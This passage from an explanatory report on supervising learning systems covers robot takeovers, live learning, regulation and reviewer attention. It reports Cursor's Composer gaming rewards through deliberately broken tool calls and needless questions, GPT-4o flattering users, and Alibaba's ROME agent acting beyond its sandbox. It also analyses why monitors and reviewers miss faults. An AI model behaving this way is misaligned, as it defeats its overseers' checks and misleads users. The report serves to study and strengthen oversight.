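Li and colleagues also had to deal with human reaction time. Suppose the car swerves towards a cone and then starts to brake, just as the person grabs the wheel. A fixed penalty at that moment would punish the braking, which was correct. HACO's cost therefore depends on how much the two actions differ:

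cost = 1 − cos(angle between the car's action and the person's action).

An action here is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. If the car accelerates straight ahead while the person brakes, the actions point in opposite directions and the penalty is 2. If both brake in the same way, the penalty is 0. The car receives this penalty only at the first step of each takeover. This worked better than a fixed penalty, although the swerve that caused the problem may still go unpunished.

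Proxy Value Propagation, a 2023 method from some of the same researchers, likewise trains the learner to prefer the person's actions.

### When people step in

Operators sometimes take over for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The recordings cover about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps.

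To judge these takeovers, the researchers trained a separate expert policy for each task and used it to estimate V(s), the value of being in state s. Value is higher the closer the robot is to finishing. They then compared two explanations of why people step in. One was that the robot had just chosen a bad action. The other was that it had made too little progress over the last k steps:

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ,

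where δ is a threshold fitted to the data. The quality of the latest action was almost the same whether or not people took over. Lack of progress was a better predictor. It flagged 61% of the takeover steps in new data, compared with 45% for bad actions. But it also raised many false alarms, and only about one in six of the steps it flagged was a takeover.

This is less surprising given that the participants' job was to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, and that nothing in the tasks could hurt anyone. The study shows that most recorded takeovers can come from impatience with a slow robot, but it doesn't show that people ignore danger.

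The corrections were often poor. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, and 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from finishing. People did better when they demonstrated the whole task. Their demonstrations took about 1.9 times as many steps as the expert policy, while their corrections corresponded to about 3.2 times as many. One possible reason is that an operator who takes over inherits a situation they did not create, which was also the objection to Kosoy's sane mentor. All eight participants already knew how to operate robots, so beginners might do worse.

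However, these scores measure speed, not safety. If an operator pulls the arm back from a fragile object, the study would count that as a bad correction because the arm moved away from the goal.

### How interruptions bias learning

Takeovers also change the experience that the robot learns from. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for delivering a shelf by a short route past a loading bay, or 6 points for taking a long route. On half of its short-route trips, people are working in the bay and the operator parks the robot there, so it earns nothing. The short route then earns 5 points on average, and a robot that learns from these results will switch to the long one. The takeovers have changed its behaviour, although its reward doesn't take the people in the bay into account.

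Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They call a learner safely interruptible if it ends up with the policy it would have learned without interruptions. They showed that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property and that Sarsa, a similar algorithm, does not.

Both algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, they move this estimate towards a target:

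- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next

At the loading bay, driving on is worth 10 points and parking is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher number every time, so it values the short route at 10 (taking γ as 1). Sarsa uses 10 on half the trips and 0 on the others, so its value for the route averages 5. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update using the action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the one the operator imposed.

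The guarantee holds only if Q-learning keeps trying every action in every state, so the operator must sometimes let the robot carry on. If the operator parks it at the bay every time, the robot never learns the value of driving on. Letting it carry on is harmless if the operator stops the robot because a shift is ending, but unacceptable if driving on could kill someone.

It is also unclear whether a robot should ignore interruptions. Ignoring them keeps it from learning to avoid its operator, which might lead it to work wherever the operator can't see it. But a robot that ignores every takeover will keep approaching the busy loading bay, and the operator will have to keep stopping it there. RLIF and HACO do the opposite and teach the robot that a takeover is a bad sign. This works better when the operator steps in because of danger, but worse when the takeover has nothing to do with what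 the robot did.

### Credit for being rescued

HIL-SERL calculates its targets from the robot's own next action, much like the corrected version of Sarsa, but takeovers can still bias it in the other direction. Suppose the robot fumbles with a memory card for ten steps, then the operator takes over and inserts it 30 steps later, which earns the robot one point. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 2%, the start of the fumbling can seem to be worth 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45 points, even though it might have been worth nothing without the operator.

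In principle, the target should prevent this, because it depends on what the robot's own action would be worth at the moment of the takeover. But the operator replaced that action, so the data don't show where it would have led. The neural network has to estimate its value, probably from nearby successful actions. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the robot's value estimates and make training unstable.

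Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, reduce the credit that the robot's poor actions get from a later rescue. Their method, PACT, first learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of a task the robot has completed. After each successful attempt that included a takeover, it looks for a stretch beforehand in which this estimate fell. It then compares the values that the robot's network gives to the two actions at the takeover:

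A = Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, person's action), or 0 if this is negative.

When A is positive, the network prefers the action that made the person step in. PACT subtracts A from the learning targets at the end of the bad stretch and a smaller amount near its start, where the blame is less certain. It also pushes the policy directly towards the person's action.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT raised the average success rate from HIL-SERL's 58.0% to 82.5% and cut the intervention rate from 47.1% to 32.3%. In every task, HIL-SERL overestimated the value of the bad stretches and PACT underestimated it. The researchers measured these errors against the reward the robot eventually received with the person's help. The true value of the robot's own behaviour was probably lower, so PACT's underestimates may be smaller than measured.

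PACT assumes that the person's action is the better one. In the recordings of Teegavarapu and colleagues, this was false for 30% to 48% of corrections, and in such cases PACT could penalise the robot for acting correctly. Their own method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a suggestion by giving the robot a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover, which encourages it to explore in the direction the person chose. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus matters less and the task reward determines what the robot learns.

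A simple bonus would recreate HACO's problem, because the robot would learn that getting into trouble leads to a rewarding takeover. Q-OIL therefore keeps two sets of value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other contains only the task reward, and only this set passes value back to earlier steps, so the bonus doesn't raise the value of the moments before a takeover. When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts, while the best competing method never completed the task. Q-OIL also reduced the share of steps under human control from 25% to 18%.

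### Replacing the operator

Several groups have tried to automate the takeovers. *UniIntervene* describes software that estimates how valuable the robot's situation is and steps in when this value stops rising for a while. It then finds a similar failure in its memory and steers the robot towards a good state that was reached after that failure. On five tasks, the average human intervention rate fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL alone to 14.6%. Success rose from 81% to 88%, but with only 20 test attempts per task, this difference could be due to chance.

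The software detects stalled progress rather than danger, so it can miss a hazard while the robot is making good progress, as the Spot robot's calling policy can. The study's two main measures, success rate and intervention rate, would not record an injury. The paper leaves rare and unsafe failures to the human supervisor.

AutoSERL, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the operator's corrections with geometric rules based on a single demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the demonstrated path, the software moves it back to within 5 mm, unless that would move it backwards. If the gripper gets stuck near the object, the software moves it to a safe point on the path and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the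 software stops intervening altogether.

The robot succeeded in all 50 test attempts at each of six tasks, after 8 to 45 minutes of training. On five of the tasks, it learned at least as fast as with HIL-SERL. It also improved on an inefficient 99-step demonstration of one task, learning to do the task in 54 steps. Stopping the interventions was important for this kind of improvement. In a drawer-opening task where interventions continued throughout, performance peaked and then declined.

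The researchers call the replay a "safety recovery mechanism", but it starts when the robot is stuck. They did not report collisions or damage. The demonstrated path avoids obstacles only because the person who recorded it did. If someone reached across that path during training, the rules could steer the gripper back towards their arm. A person also still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

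The successor to UniIntervene, *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), learns during training when to let the robot act, when to guide it back to a demonstrated path, and when to hand control to a program written for the task. It regularly gives the robot a stretch without help to see how well it copes. Its tests compared four systems on five real-robot tasks:

| System | Steps under human control | Success rate |
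|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

Some kind of intervention was in progress for 56% of the training steps, so the robot was far less independent than the figure of 0.8% suggests. Software carried out nearly all of this intervention, making the routine corrections. People still had to take over when there was danger, mainly early in training, when the inexperienced robot could get into unsafe states.

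### What a falling intervention rate can mean

Researchers often present a falling intervention rate as a sign of progress, and for the robot's skill it usually is. As a measure of safety it is ambiguous, because people take over less often both when the robot behaves better and when they notice less. For example, suppose an operator takes over only to prevent accidents:

| | Dangerous attempts | Takeovers | Accidents |
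|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Tenth hour, safer robot | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Tenth hour, less attentive operator | 50 | 25 | 25 |

In both versions of the tenth hour, takeovers have fallen by almost three quarters, so a log of takeovers would look the same. In the first version, the catch rate has stayed at about 95% and accidents have nearly stopped. In the second, the catch rate has dropped to 50% and there are five times as many accidents as at the start.

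Real logs are harder to interpret because most takeovers may have nothing to do with danger. If 980 of 1,000 takeovers are for stalled progress and 20 are for danger, the total can fall to 240 even as takeovers for danger double to 40. The total would also fall if software took over the routine corrections.

A takeover rate that ends at zero describes only the end of training, but a robot is likely to explore most dangerously at the start, when it is untrained. Engineers can restore an earlier version of a policy after a bad update, but as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, rolling back the software does not repair a damaged object.

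To measure the catch rate, researchers would have to note the reason for each takeover, and someone other than the operator would have to search the recordings for accidents and for dangerous moments that ended well by luck. This would take little extra effort in an experiment that already has cameras on the robot and a person watching it for hours.

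## How is a system supervised when it keeps learning after release?

Some companies use live learning, updating a released system from its interactions with real users or surroundings. An operator can watch a robot arm for the few hours it takes to learn a task, but a company cannot assign an operator to every user of its software. Staff instead supervise live learning mainly by choosing which reactions count as rewards and by testing each new version. This oversight shapes the system's general behavior rather than its single actions, and users often encounter bad behavior before the staff do.

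### A new version every five hours

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in model, Composer, that can read a programmer's files, edit them and run commands on the programmer's computer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains Composer on the reactions of the people who use it. Simulated training works well for coding because a simulated computer can closely match a real one. The person at the keyboard is much harder to simulate, which is also the main safety weakness of robot simulators. Live learning avoids this problem by using real people. Each cycle has five steps:

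1. Programmers work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond to it.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training software adjusts all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make well-received responses more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it is not significantly worse than the last one.
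5. If the results are good, the new version goes out to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Cursor keeps the cycle short because user reactions, which are a noisy signal, are most useful for training the same version that produced them. Training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. The share of edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the first two measures are close to what the training rewards. The results show little about harm that users don't notice. An edit that opens a security hole may stay in the code for months because nobody has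 found the hole, and it would count as a success on the first measure.

Composer explores in two ways. Like other language models, it picks its words partly at random, so it tries different responses to similar requests. Each new version is also a trial, because nobody knows exactly how a change to all the weights will affect its behaviour. Only the programmer is in a position to stop a bad command before it runs, since Cursor's staff see the result later in the data.

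### How Composer got around its rewards

Jackson and colleagues report two occasions on which Composer learned to avoid penalties without doing its job better. Researchers call this reward hacking.

One of them involved tool calls, the instructions Composer sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out every training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to send deliberately broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

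For example, suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task. A real attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call, which the training ignores, in effect scores 0. Training therefore makes real attempts at this task less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, broken calls become more likely, even though training never rewarded them. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) points out that the model did not have to know it was gaming the system. The Road Runner learner got past the blocker in much the same way.

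Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than an attempt with any chance of success. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they found the problem.

The other case was harder to recognise as a fault, because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it could lose points for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a correction the share of responses that included an edit would have fallen steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function until the editing rate was stable.

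The theorems about mentors support asking a person before a risky step, but the learners in them have a limit on their queries or a rule that makes queries rarer as they learn. Composer was not penalized for asking questions, so asking, normally a safeguard, became a way to avoid work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live learning makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument works well for faults that annoy users but less well for faults they can't see, and a complaint helps only if it reaches the staff or the reward. The users who got broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but the training data left those cases out. Switching to simulated training would not eliminate the problem, since Cursor's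 *Composer 2.5* also reports unexpected reward hacking on a later model's artificial training tasks.

### What the tests before release can miss

A catch rate for updates works like a catch rate for actions. A five-hour cycle allows at most 1,752 versions a year. If 1% of them have a serious fault and the tests catch 90% of those, about two faulty versions a year reach users. Cursor has not published either percentage, so the two used here only illustrate the scale.

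A catch rate of 90% would also be optimistic for a fault that rarely appears. Suppose a new version deletes the wrong files in one of every 10,000 tasks. A test with 1,000 tasks has only a 10% chance of triggering the fault, and it would take about 30,000 tasks to raise that chance to 95%. If users send 100,000 requests an hour, they will run into the fault about ten times in the first hour. Even if staff found it immediately and released a corrected version five hours later, about 50 users would already have lost files. Restoring the previous version would be quicker and limit the losses.

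A check that compares each version only with the one before it can also miss a slow decline. For example, if the editing rate falls by 0.5% with each version and the alarm goes off at a 1% drop, the rate can fall by almost 10% in 20 versions, or about four days, without an alarm. Comparing each version with a fixed one from a month earlier would reveal the decline. Watching the editing rate over time would also reveal it, and is how Cursor's staff could see that Composer was avoiding edits.

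The short cycle also leaves people little time to examine each new version, and nobody could study a model's behaviour thoroughly several times a day. Jackson and colleagues describe the tests that a new version must pass but do not mention anyone who tries it out or approves it.

Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as Composer takes on longer tasks. It now usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a future version might work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished piece of work. The user would also be absent during the work, so there might be nobody to stop a dangerous command. Cursor is also exploring versions adapted to particular organisations. These could be more useful to each customer, but staff would have more versions to check, and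 each version would have fewer users who could reveal its faults.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

More time and more human testers do not guarantee a better decision. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

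This was a slower kind of live learning than Cursor's. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, it trained the model further by having it write responses and scoring them with a weighted combination of reward signals. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

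Before the release, the update went through several kinds of review:

- Standard sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality gave generally good results.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery.
- Experienced staff held long conversations with the model. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery.
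- In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

A few experts had vague misgivings about an OpenAI update with good test results. OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal that the update had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and a test based on their ratings will show an improvement. Only the testers judged the model without depending on ratings or a fixed set of questions, and they were the ones who sensed a problem. They noticed part of the danger but lacked the power to change the outcome, a power that Sterz and colleagues list as a condition of effective oversight.

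The testers were right in hindsight, but that doesn't prove their doubts should always block a release. If testers find something slightly off in nearly every update, acting on every doubt would stop most updates. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so nobody can calculate how many good updates a stricter rule would have blocked.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. This reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was fairly quick, but users had the flattering model for more than two days before the first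 correction.

OpenAI then said it would treat faults in general behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also added tests for flattery, planned to let volunteers try some updates before release, and promised to announce even small updates. In the shorter account, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

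That last change deals with a general weakness of live learning. A user can press thumbs-up within seconds, but may not learn for weeks that the advice was bad. Waiting longer for feedback would make the reward more accurate but slow the learning, and a five-hour cycle leaves almost no time to wait.

### Warnings from outside the training process

Rewards and test scores may not show what a system does between receiving a task and finishing it. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes a case from Alibaba. ROME learned by trial and error to carry out software tasks with tools, inside an environment meant to contain it. During training, it went beyond the limits of that environment, taking actions that nobody had asked for and that its tasks did not require.

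The team learned of this from security alerts, not from its training curves (graphs of how well a model is learning). A firewall had flagged suspicious network traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside attack. But the alerts kept returning over several training runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with records of the agent's actions. The traffic matched episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code.

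This happened before release, not during live learning, but it shows why a company should not rely only on measures connected to the reward. The firewall was there for ordinary security, and it worked because it checked the agent's actions regardless of their effect on the agent's score. But it could detect only suspicious network activity, so it probably would not have raised an alert if the agent had deleted a file on the same machine.

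In response, the team created tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of how to complete them safely, and used both in later training. One aim was to teach the agent not to do anything irreversible without explicit permission.

### What EU law will require

Cursor and OpenAI designed these checks themselves. The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their use. The category covers uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification and hiring, and certain products listed in Annex I that already have their own safety rules. A general coding assistant or chatbot would usually fall outside it. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

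Article 14 covers oversight while a system is in use. Besides the stop function, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly and override it. According to the text published by the European Commission, overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border control. The article limits individual outputs and actions, and the people who check them usually work for the deployer.

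The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs could help someone later count the dangers that the overseers missed, although the article does not require this.

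The European Commission's *Article 15* deals with learning directly, which neither of the other two articles does. Under its fourth paragraph, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring program learns from the performance of the people a company hires. If it wrongly rejects most applicants from one school, the company hires few of them, and the program gets little evidence that it was wrong. The provider must design the system to limit such feedback loops and must address any that remain. GPT-4o's training on users' ratings carried a similar danger, though this rule would not usually apply to a general chatbot.

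None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The duties will cover systems already on the market by those dates only if their designs later change significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

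The amendment also affects the warehouse robot. It moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's requirements do not apply directly, and it obliges the Commission to add matching ones to the EU's machinery rules. These must reflect the section of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 15. The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, so the duty to assign competent overseers may not apply to the warehouse in the same form.

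### Approving changes in advance

Both the EU and the United States have chosen to assess a range of future changes in advance. Requiring a new official assessment after every update would make live learning impossible, but if the law required only one, at release, the system could change into something nobody had assessed.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, whenever it undergoes a "substantial modification". *Article 43(4)* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it beforehand and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. *Recital 128*, an explanatory note to the Act, adds that the first assessment must have covered such changes.

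For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so it both decides how far its system may change and checks whether that range is acceptable. An outside body may have to take part for biometric systems and some regulated products. Article 43 does not specify how narrow the range has to be, so a provider could try to describe it very broadly. The 2026 amendment left this exception unchanged.

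The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives its own staff a larger role. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device that uses AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one.

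For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it every month on new scans. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a test set and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans. A change needs a new application if it is missing from the plan or cannot meet the plan's criteria, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. Healthcare Dive reported that, under the 2024 version of the guidance, manufacturers should specify whether they will make changes automatically or manually, and changes must stay within the device's intended use. Using the stroke program to look for tumours would therefore need a separate application.

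The guidance also covers "continuous learning", in which software makes the changes automatically. StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, confirms that the 2025 version still does. So a person does not have to approve every update, but someone at the agency has reviewed the tests that each update must pass.

Two details in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the earlier version, address problems that Cursor and OpenAI faced. Test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different hospitals or other sites, so that a test is less likely to repeat the training's mistakes, as OpenAI's A/B test did. A manufacturer that seeks approval for a new device because it is similar to one already on sale must compare it with the older device as the FDA first authorised it, before any changes under a plan. This prevents a series of small changes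 from lowering the standard for later devices.

| Rule | What it limits | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Outputs and actions during use | Overseers, with tools from the provider |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | The effect of outputs on later learning | The provider |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Who may oversee, and when use must stop | The deployer |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | The range of learned changes | Usually the provider, once; sometimes an outside body |
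| FDA change plan | The planned changes and the tests for each update | The FDA reviews the plan once; the manufacturer tests each update |

Both systems depend on someone predicting how the software might change. Cursor's staff probably would not have predicted that Composer would ask needless questions to avoid editing. But they could have set limits on its editing rate, so that a sharp fall would stop the updates whatever the cause. A plan that sets limits on measured results can therefore catch unforeseen faults, as long as they affect something the plan measures. But the stroke program could still find 95% of strokes overall even if it began to miss one rare but deadly kind.

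### Can the law rely on human overseers?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that many laws place too much trust in human overseers. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, creating "a false sense of security" and letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the results. Green also told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

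In the published version of the paper, Green (2022) proposes oversight by institutions as an alternative. An agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public should then be able to review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not rely on overseers alone. Article 14 presents oversight as a protection against risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, which partly answers the complaint that overseers have responsibility without power. The Act also mentions automation bias. Removing human oversight because it is imperfect would take away a chance to catch dangers nobody specified. A warehouse supervisor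 who stops half of the dangerous actions is still useful, as long as the company does not assume the supervisor stops them all.

This is a reasonable defence of having overseers, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence. Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but Article 14 requires no such figure for its overseers, so a company can comply without measuring how often they catch errors. Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it either. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question why the Act singles out this bias and argue that the way it divides responsibility between providers and deployers doesn't match the bias's causes. For instance, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer must review per hour.

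Green was writing about government decisions. His demand for evidence that overseers can catch mistakes is harder to meet when a system keeps learning. Evidence from January's version may not apply to June's, because the mistakes will have changed. The FDA's approach comes closer to what he wants, since a public agency reviews the manufacturer's testing methods before the first update, but those methods test the device and not the people who use it.

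A company could collect some of this evidence by training versions with known bad habits, such as asking needless questions or deleting files without permission, and mixing them in with the real candidates for release. If its tests and reviewers stopped 90 of 100 such versions, the true catch rate for faults of that kind would probably be between 82% and 95%. The rate could be lower for faults that nobody had thought to include.

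## How much do tired or busy reviewers miss?

Safety plans that depend on human overseers rarely include an estimate of how much those overseers miss, but researchers have measured this in several settings. In one hospital, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had slipped into their ordinary work. In a 2026 experiment, people who approved a software agent's commands one at a time let 86% of the dangerous ones through. Psychologists have several explanations for such misses, and each suggests a different remedy.

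### Watching for a rare signal

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they noticed fewer signals the longer they watched. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory task Mackworth designed to imitate their job. For two hours, people watched a clock hand move in regular steps around a plain white background, and they had to report the rare occasions when it made a double jump.

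*Vigilance and Target Detection*, which reviews this research with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, it was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. If the same pattern holds for a warehouse supervisor who watches robots for eight hours without a break, the supervisor will be less accurate for more than 90% of the shift than at the start.

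Mackworth also found ways to reduce the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, lists giving people a half-hour break, interrupting them with a telephone call, and telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes helped considerably.

Some researchers doubt that the laboratory results apply to real work, where people have more at stake and more control over their pace. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers did not get worse at detecting cancer over time. But they also cite realistic studies of automated driving in which drivers did get worse at noticing critical events. Supervising a robot that mostly behaves well is probably more like supervising an automated car than reading mammograms.

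### When almost nothing is dangerous

Mackworth's observers had only a moment to notice each signal, but people also miss rare targets when they can look for as long as they like. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. As Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. In a later test, which Wolfe described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% when 2% did.

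These volunteers knew that no plane would crash. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested professionals at work. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not recognise the added cases. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the scans showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 added mammograms in a single session of about three hours.

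The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers in their normal work and 12% in the test session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible to at least some experts. The comparison is imperfect because the clinic and the test session differed in more than the number of cancers. But any effect of motivation should have helped in the clinic, where the radiologists believed every scan belonged to a patient waiting for a result.

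When dangerous actions are rare, reviewers miss a larger share of them, which partly cancels the benefit of a safer learner. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 actions and misses dangerous ones at the rates in Wolfe's 2005 experiment. If 500 are dangerous, the reviewer misses 7%, or 35. If only ten are dangerous, the reviewer misses 30%, or three. The number of dangerous actions has fallen fiftyfold, but the number that get through has fallen only about twelvefold.

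Reviewers are especially likely to miss rare kinds of danger. In *Airport Scanner*, a mobile game, players search luggage for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appear less than 0.15% of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found these items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The figures come from *The ultra-rare-item effect*, in which Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. This is only a game, and players may also be less familiar with the rarest items. But a warehouse supervisor would also be less familiar with rare dangers, and may have seen hundreds of blocked aisles but never a person lying behind a shelf.

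### Tired, careless or sensible?

One explanation for the decline is that watching uses up a limited supply of attention. This fits the evidence that the decline is often steeper when the task is harder, and that lack of sleep makes it worse. The obvious remedy is shorter shifts and regular breaks.

A second explanation is monotony. When nothing happens, people's minds wander and they carry on out of habit. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, and others in which a more varied task improved detection. If monotony is the problem, a supervisor needs more to do rather than more rest.

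Fleck and Mitroff found that people can miss rare targets because they answer "no" out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without this key, the miss rate rose from 10% when half the pictures contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. With the key, it rose only from 4% to 10%, an increase that could have been due to chance. People had often seen the tool but had already pressed "no".

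This suggests that a coding agent should wait a few seconds after an approval before running a command, so that the person can withdraw it. However, the participants typically answered in under three seconds, and Fleck and Mitroff expected such slips to matter less in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on each image. Evans and colleagues later showed that experts can still miss rare cancers in the clinic.

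The remaining explanation is that people respond sensibly to rare danger. Wolfe compares it to looking for lions. Searching for a long time and shouting at the sight of something light brown would be reasonable on safari, but not in a city park. The same is true for a programmer who approves commands. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and reading each one carefully takes ten seconds, finding a dangerous command takes about 28 hours. Skipping the reading is the better choice if the damage would take an afternoon to repair, but not if it would be catastrophic, and a programmer used to harmless commands may skip it in both cases.

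### Seeing less or demanding more evidence

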